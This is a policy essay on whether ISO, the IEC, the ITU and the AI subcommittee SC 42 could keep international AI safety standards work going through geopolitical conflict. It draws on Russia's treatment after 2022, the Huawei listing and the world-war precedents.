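The ITU, ISO and IEC still cooperate on AI despite the dispute, through an arrangement called the World Standards Cooperation. With the IEEE, they have built a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications. A joint group has also published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. The ITU and the ISO/IEC committees have developed some standards together, including one for compressing images with AI.

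ISO, the IEC and the ITU also hold an annual International AI Standards Summit. The first took place in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside the ITU's standardization assembly. The second, in Seoul in December 2025, adopted the Seoul Statement on how to develop international AI standards. In it, the three organisations made general commitments to take more account of AI's effects on society, improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights, involve more kinds of people in the work, and help countries build skills.

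None of these is a specific commitment on frontier safety, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities, a threshold for stopping development or a system for reporting incidents. The ITU's March 2026 report to its Council covered the statement in one sentence, which did not mention safety. The promise on social effects could support safety work, since an assessment of how a model affects society might include its use by criminals, but a committee could keep that promise without examining catastrophic risks.

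The vagueness probably made the statement easier to adopt. It also means the statement gives the ITU little protection if member governments want to stop its work on AI governance, because they can override a summit statement by amending a resolution. ISO and the IEC do not take instructions from the Plenipotentiary Conference, so their joint subcommittee on AI could continue to write guidance on governance and risk even if the United States eventually obtained the ban it proposed for Doha. However, the subcommittee would have to work without the ITU and would lose some of the ITU's reach among governments in developing countries.

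## What the cases have in common, and whether safety cooperation could rest on them

The main cases compare as follows on the five layers of political insulation.

| Case | Membership | Attendance | Leadership | Content | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in ISO and the IEC | Kept | Still allowed | Russian-led work paused; three bids for secretariats failed | No clear change | Germany's DIN stopped selling standards to Russia |
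| Russia in CEN and CENELEC | Never a member; partnership suspended | Ended | None known | No direct Russian input | Unknown |
| Russian companies in the aerospace group (IAQG) | Suspended | Ended | Ended | No Russian input | Group stopped recognising certificates |
| Russia in the ITU | Kept | Kept, with payment problems | Lost most elections | Regional proposals still passed | Unknown |
| Huawei after the 2019 US listing | Kept | Huawei stayed; some American companies went quiet | Unknown | Less American input | Unknown |
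| United States and China in SC 42 | Kept | Kept | Shared; China gained a working group | Work continued, with little on severe risks | Partial |
| United States and China in the ITU | Kept | Kept | American re-elected unopposed | Open dispute over AI governance | Unknown |

### Which layers held

No country in these cases lost its membership of ISO, the IEC or the ITU, or its formal right to attend. The aerospace group, however, suspended its Russian member companies and barred them from its meetings. Keeping the right to attend did not always keep members participating. Huawei and its American competitors could all stay in their standards committees after 2019, but some of the American companies stopped contributing.

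Leadership was the first thing Russia lost, with ISO, the IEC and the ITU all limiting it within 13 days of the invasion. Between the United States and China, however, leadership has been one of the least contested areas. A Chinese expert took over an SC 42 working group from an American, and nobody ran against the American Secretary-General of the ITU. Each side uses what it controls. Other members withheld posts from Russia because they control appointments. Washington controls what American companies may release, so its dispute with Huawei first affected what Americans said in meetings.

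CEN, CENELEC and the aerospace group excluded Russians more because their members largely agreed about the war than because the bodies were regional. The RCC, the group of post-Soviet telecoms authorities, is also regional, and a Russian chaired its coordination meetings at the ITU's 2022 assembly. A worldwide membership didn't always prevent exclusion either, since the IEEE, which is based in the United States, briefly kept Huawei employees out of peer review for that reason.

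Four of the seven rows come from one invasion, and many governments and national bodies appear in several of them. The table therefore contains evidence from two conflicts, which is a small base for any general rule.

### Why the outcomes differed

Legal form only partly explains how these bodies treated Russia. ISO, an association, and the ITU, a treaty organisation, both kept Russia as a member, while CEN and CENELEC, which are non-governmental like ISO, ended ties with it. Legal form did affect who decided and how publicly. Governments voted on Russian candidates in the ITU, whereas ISO and the IEC settled their positions on Russia by letter.

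ISO has also proved durable. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) drew on interviews with 11 current and former ISO officials and found no crisis that had truly threatened the organization's survival. But officials have an interest in that conclusion, and ISO has never been through a war between its most important members.

The decision rules explain more. If members do nothing, a country remains a member, but a chair's term runs out and somebody has to approve a successor. Russia's opponents in the ITU needed a majority on one list of names, at a meeting that was already filling those posts. To exclude Russia from ISO, its opponents would have had to persuade the Council to use a vague power that members might later use against each other.

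Whether a standards body has a majority for excluding a country depends on who its members are. Only 53 states, little more than a quarter of the ITU's membership, voted to remove the Russian names in March 2022, while the CEN and CENELEC vote was unanimous. Russia was easier to exclude from the European bodies because it was only an outside partner. But the aerospace group suspended its own members, so membership offers little protection when all the other members agree on exclusion.

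The people who run a global body also have reasons to keep its members. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *The International Electrotechnical Commission*, attribute the IEC's survival partly to its leaders' freedom to pursue the organisation's own interests. The IEC gave China an automatic seat on its decision-making bodies in 2011 and elected a Chinese president, Yinbiao Shu, for a three-year term from January 2020. It wanted China to have a greater stake in the IEC and less reason to build a rival. Shu was still president in March 2022, when the IEC arranged the Russian pause. After a decade of drawing China in, its leaders were probably reluctant to show how the IEC expels a member.

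Attendance depended mainly on legal exemptions. In 2019, American companies had no clear and lasting exemption for meetings with Huawei, but in 2022 ANSI could rely on a decade of Treasury guidance for meetings with Russians.

Low stakes could also explain much of the pattern, which would be bad news for AI safety. Western governments could tolerate Russians in committees on cranes and amusement rides because little depended on those committees. The IEC also lost little from the pause. According to Delimatsis and colleagues, Russia held one of its technical committee secretariats in 2000 and none by January 2022, so the pause can have affected only lesser posts. Governments fought openly over subjects they cared about, such as New IP and AI governance in the ITU. No standards body in these cases has had to protect work that was both valuable and sensitive during a complete break between its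 main participants.

### The published case for cooperation

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made a detailed case for these venues when SC 42 was a year old and its trustworthiness group was still drafting its first three technical reports. Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices and build trust between states and laboratories. Standards bodies give experts a tested way to settle disagreements, and governments and large companies can then require the resulting standards through regulation, purchasing and contracts.

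The argument about trust relies on what Cihon calls "partial openness". A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard tells its rivals something about how it works without showing them its models. This suits competitors who want reassurance but cannot share everything. The commitment reassures them only if someone can check it, and a rival government may not believe a check carried out by the laboratory's own country.

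Cihon also separates standards that companies want to follow from those that need enforcement. A phone maker gains from making its phones compatible with others, but a factory can save money by ignoring a pollution standard. Frontier safety standards are usually closer to pollution standards, because the developer pays for slow, careful testing while everyone shares the benefit. Cihon's most encouraging example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries by 2017. Certifying a single site could cost more than $100,000, but companies paid because the certificate improved their standing with regulators. Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 did not solve the larger environmental problems and that standards for fundamental AI research would have no precedent.

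This kind of enforcement is less insulated from politics than the standard itself. A certificate is useful only while customers and regulators accept it, and the aerospace group stopped recognising Russian certificates without changing its standards.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes bringing in government institutes that study and test advanced AI. It compares three groups of countries that could write safety standards.

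| Who takes part | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

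The paper recommends using all three, and suggests that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42. This is sensible, but the comparison omits durability. A group without China could keep working through a US–China rupture, though it would offer no contact with Chinese experts. Direct talks between the two governments would probably stop first, since according to the paper they would need strong political backing. SC 42 rates lowest on speed and expertise, but it is the most likely of the three to keep both countries as members.

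Interpretability, the standard suggested for SC 42, is also an odd choice. It means working out how a model produces its answers, and the paper notes that the US standards agency thinks it needs more basic science before standardisation. Terminology, which the paper also assigns to SC 42, is a better fit. The low rating for expertise is easier to fix, because a national body can appoint institute staff to a working group.

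*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of safety work against the risks of cooperation. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI look easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

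Most standards count as protocols in this sense. Experts who write down a practice that both sides already know reveal little, and they do not need access to each other's systems. The paper's historical example involved slightly more disclosure. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

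The paper does not measure the benefits of cooperation, so it shows where rivals could work together more safely but not where they would achieve the most.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that standards bodies are slow. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, committees typically revise a standard only every five years. But they can start a revision sooner, and they have become faster at writing new standards. Delimatsis and colleagues report that an IEC standard took five to eight years in the 1980s but less than three on average by the early 2000s. Even three years is tolerable only for texts that change slowly, such as definitions and reporting forms.

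Critics can also point out that SC 42 has produced little on frontier risks. It has named several dangers but has not standardised a test for any of them. Cihon offers a possible reply from the history of ozone protection, which shows that a thin text can be a useful beginning. Countries first agreed on a general framework, the Vienna Convention, and later on the much stronger Montreal Protocol. But governments negotiated the Protocol because they wanted it, and SC 42 cannot make them want a stronger agreement on AI. If relations broke down, SC 42 might not get beyond its first, thin texts.

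The third complaint is that industry dominates. Private employers with a commercial interest pay for most of the IEC's experts, and Delimatsis and colleagues found very little participation by consumers. The IEC's online tool for public comments had registered only a few. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) defends market-driven standards on the grounds that businesses bring expertise and practical knowledge. That argument is self-interested but partly right, because frontier developers know things about their models that nobody else does. In 2019 Cihon worried that the leading AI laboratories were absent from standards work. A committee may therefore have many industry members and still lack the companies whose knowledge frontier safety needs.

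More government involvement could balance company interests, and some is hard to avoid. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, observes in *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* that the usual picture of standards as voluntary and industry-led becomes less clear when they deal with social questions. But the American think tank Brookings (2024) warns that government engagement can undermine the bottom-up, research-driven approach that makes the system effective. Government scientists would add public-interest expertise to working groups, but their involvement would probably weaken political insulation because a foreign ministry can withdraw them more easily than it can withdraw company engineers. Safety institutes could reduce this problem by advising national bodies and publishing their research, without becoming a country's only representatives.

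Rivalry over influence is a harder objection to answer. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the country that sets standards can strengthen its technological lead and its companies' position in foreign markets. If they are also right that China's government uses "safety" partly to mean political control, a joint text could hide two different aims. Bucknall and colleagues agree that states and companies use standards to advance their own interests, but consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception. Barrett cites experts who warn that a government-led overhaul, prompted by exaggerated fears of Chinese control, could damage the standards bodies.

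The best reply is that rivalry gives countries a reason to stay, because any country that leaves gives up influence to the others. This holds only while countries have no better alternative. Observers quoted by Delimatsis and colleagues report that China has used its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to persuade partner countries to accept Chinese standards, and Chinese officials have occasionally talked of setting up new standards bodies in those countries. If China could get most of what it wanted from such a body, the fear of losing influence in ISO would no longer keep it from leaving.

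Another objection to neutrality is moral. A seat in ISO gives an aggressor technical knowledge, professional contacts and a way to claim that it remains a normal member of international society. Russia's delegation made very similar claims after ISO's assembly in September 2022. Pump Industry reported that Standards Australia wanted a stronger response but continued to support its experts' work, which it described as part of a "multilateral rules-based international order".

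The reply is stronger for AI safety than for most subjects. An accident with an aggressor's AI model could harm people anywhere, including in the country under attack. Excluding the aggressor's engineers from a discussion on incident reports would also do little to end a war. This does not justify teaching them anything with a military use. The ITU's treatment of Russia is a reasonable compromise, because members withheld prestigious posts while Russian delegates could still take part in technical work.

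### The openness problem

ANSI's guidance and the Commerce Department's exemption both protect standards work because it is open or leads to a published text, but much of the most useful knowledge about frontier safety is not open. A developer may keep a safeguard secret because competitors would copy it, a test because it would teach people how to do harm, or a security arrangement because thieves would study it.

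These reasons for secrecy need different solutions. A company can publish a trade secret if it thinks common safety is worth the commercial cost. Publishing a hazardous test is itself the danger, so an exemption based on openness can't help. A description of how a developer guards its weights loses much of its value once a rival's intelligence service has read it.

Knowing how to test AI models can also help developers improve them. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". The instruction helps evaluators find the limits of what a model can do, but it also improves the model's performance, and developers have built it into some reasoning systems. An engineer who shows a rival how to bring out a model's hidden abilities may therefore help improve the rival's model.

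Rivals have sometimes agreed on common rules without revealing their secrets. ISO and the IEC have a joint standard on security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out encryption, and countries could agree on these requirements while keeping their designs private. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states let each other fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues think inspectors could use similar methods to confirm that a developer protects its model weights without getting access to them.

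Checks of this kind carry risks. An inspector in a data centre might learn about its hardware and weaknesses, and a country that helped design the checking system could leave itself a way to cheat. Developing the system in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make cheating harder. ISO and the IEC do not carry out inspections themselves, so someone else would still have to.

A committee of rivals therefore works well for agreeing on things each side already knows, but poorly for sharing new information. Such agreement is still useful, because two laboratories may each know how to define an incident and yet be unable to compare their records if they chose different definitions.

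### Which safety tasks fit

| Task | What a joint committee could handle | What should stay outside |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Definitions of "incident", "loss of control" and similar words | Very little |
| Incident reports | What to record, levels of severity and deadlines | Details that would help someone repeat an attack |
| Test methods | Comparison groups, choice of participants and reporting of results | Hazardous tasks and ways of drawing out hidden abilities |
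| Checks on developers' claims | What to check and what evidence is enough | Sensitive details of chips and data centres |
| Security of model weights | General requirements and ways to confirm them | A developer's actual defences |
| Dangerous-capability results | A common format | The detailed results |

Agreeing on terms is the easiest task and has to come before the others. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a common definition of an AI incident would let countries build compatible monitoring systems. Existing public databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. A standard reporting form could not make either government admit to an accident, but it would make it easier for each to understand what the other made public, even if they were not exchanging reports.

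Test methods are only partly suited to this kind of cooperation. The 2025 paper argues that evaluations are harder for rivals to cooperate on than protocols, but a written test method is a kind of protocol. A committee could agree on the study design while each country sets its own hazardous tasks. The results would be only roughly comparable, since one country's tasks might be much easier than another's.

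Bucknall and colleagues include thresholds for stopping development or release among the subjects for multilateral cooperation. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) instead assigns them to like-minded countries, because they depend on values and on how much risk a country will accept. The 2024 paper is more convincing about the specific numbers, though a joint committee could still agree on a simple duty to set a threshold.

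Detailed results are the worst fit for a standards body. Sharing a finding that a particular model can help people make a weapon would show rivals what that model can do and show criminals which model to steal. Governments might want to exchange such a warning in an emergency, but they would need a confidential channel between a few officials rather than a committee with members from 49 countries.

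### What a war between the United States and China would do

Russia's case is weak evidence of what would happen with China. Russia is not a leading AI power, and it led only about one in seventy ISO bodies, so other members could pause those bodies' meetings and continue the rest of their work. By contrast, China held 373 ISO secretariats and convenorships in 2023, and the United States runs SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Western governments were also helping Ukraine rather than fighting Russia themselves. Russia and Ukraine both remained in ISO while at war with each other, but most committees could manage without either.

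Standards bodies can survive a long period of hostility more easily than a direct war. ISO, which had the Soviet Union as a founding member, worked throughout the Cold War, and the IEC grew to 44 countries by 1990.

The world wars are the closest precedents for a direct fight between leading members, and they are discouraging. The First World War put the IEC on hold eight years after it was founded. In 1939 ISO's predecessor, the International Federation of the National Standardizing Associations (ISA), had members on both sides, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Yates and Murphy (2007), in *Coordinating International Standards*, found that ISA tried to keep working. But by March 1941, before the United States entered the war, ISA had effectively shut down for the duration, with its files in neutral Switzerland, and the IEC had also gone into "hibernation".

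The Allies then created their own committee, which began work in July 1944, too late to help much. By May 1945 the American standards body had only just agreed to several of the committee's projects, on subjects such as radio interference, shellac and textile testing. According to an estimate in the Economist, differences between British and American screw threads had added at least £25 million to the cost of the war.

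The rest of this account is inference from those precedents and the present rules. Attendance would probably collapse first. The US exemption for standards work is an agency rule that officials could withdraw in a day, and either government could forbid its companies to deal with the enemy. Online meetings, which wartime committees did not have in 1941, remove the need to travel but do not make a forbidden conversation legal. Experts from neutral countries such as India or Brazil might continue without the Americans and Chinese, but they would lose many of the people who know most about frontier models.

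Leadership would fail in a different way than it did for Russia. ANSI runs the secretariats that send out drafts and organise votes for both SC 42 and its parent committee. If US law barred ANSI from sending documents to China, Chinese experts could lose access without any decision by ISO. The obvious remedy would be to move the secretariats to a neutral country, but members would have to agree on one during a war. Pausing everything under Chinese leadership, as ISO did with Russia, would affect a far larger share of ISO's work.

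The standards work would probably split among several groups. Neutral members might finish a few uncontroversial drafts, while other drafts would lapse after three or four years without approval. The Seoul signatories could become the core of an allied committee like the one of 1944, and China could write standards with Russia and its Belt and Road partners. Each group would work faster with only its allies, but the groups' definitions and test methods would gradually diverge.

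Membership might survive on paper for longer. The US and Chinese bodies both have permanent seats on ISO's Council, so either would find it difficult to expel the other, and both governments have treaty rights in the ITU, though either could still leave. Small procedural details could also matter. The ISA had to hold a general meeting at least every three years, so its officers arguably lost their authority in 1942. Delimatsis and colleagues explain that the IEC's looser rules let its secretary stay in office until members could meet again. The IEC resumed after the war, but American standards leaders did not want to revive the ISA, partly because enemy countries had belonged to it, and they helped to found ISO instead.

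Published standards would probably last longest. A country could stop applying one, and world trade rules allow exceptions for urgent national security problems, but nobody could take the text back. In 1940, shortly before the ISA stopped work, one of its committees approved the prefix "nano-" for one billionth. Scientists in countries that fought on both sides of the Second World War still use it.
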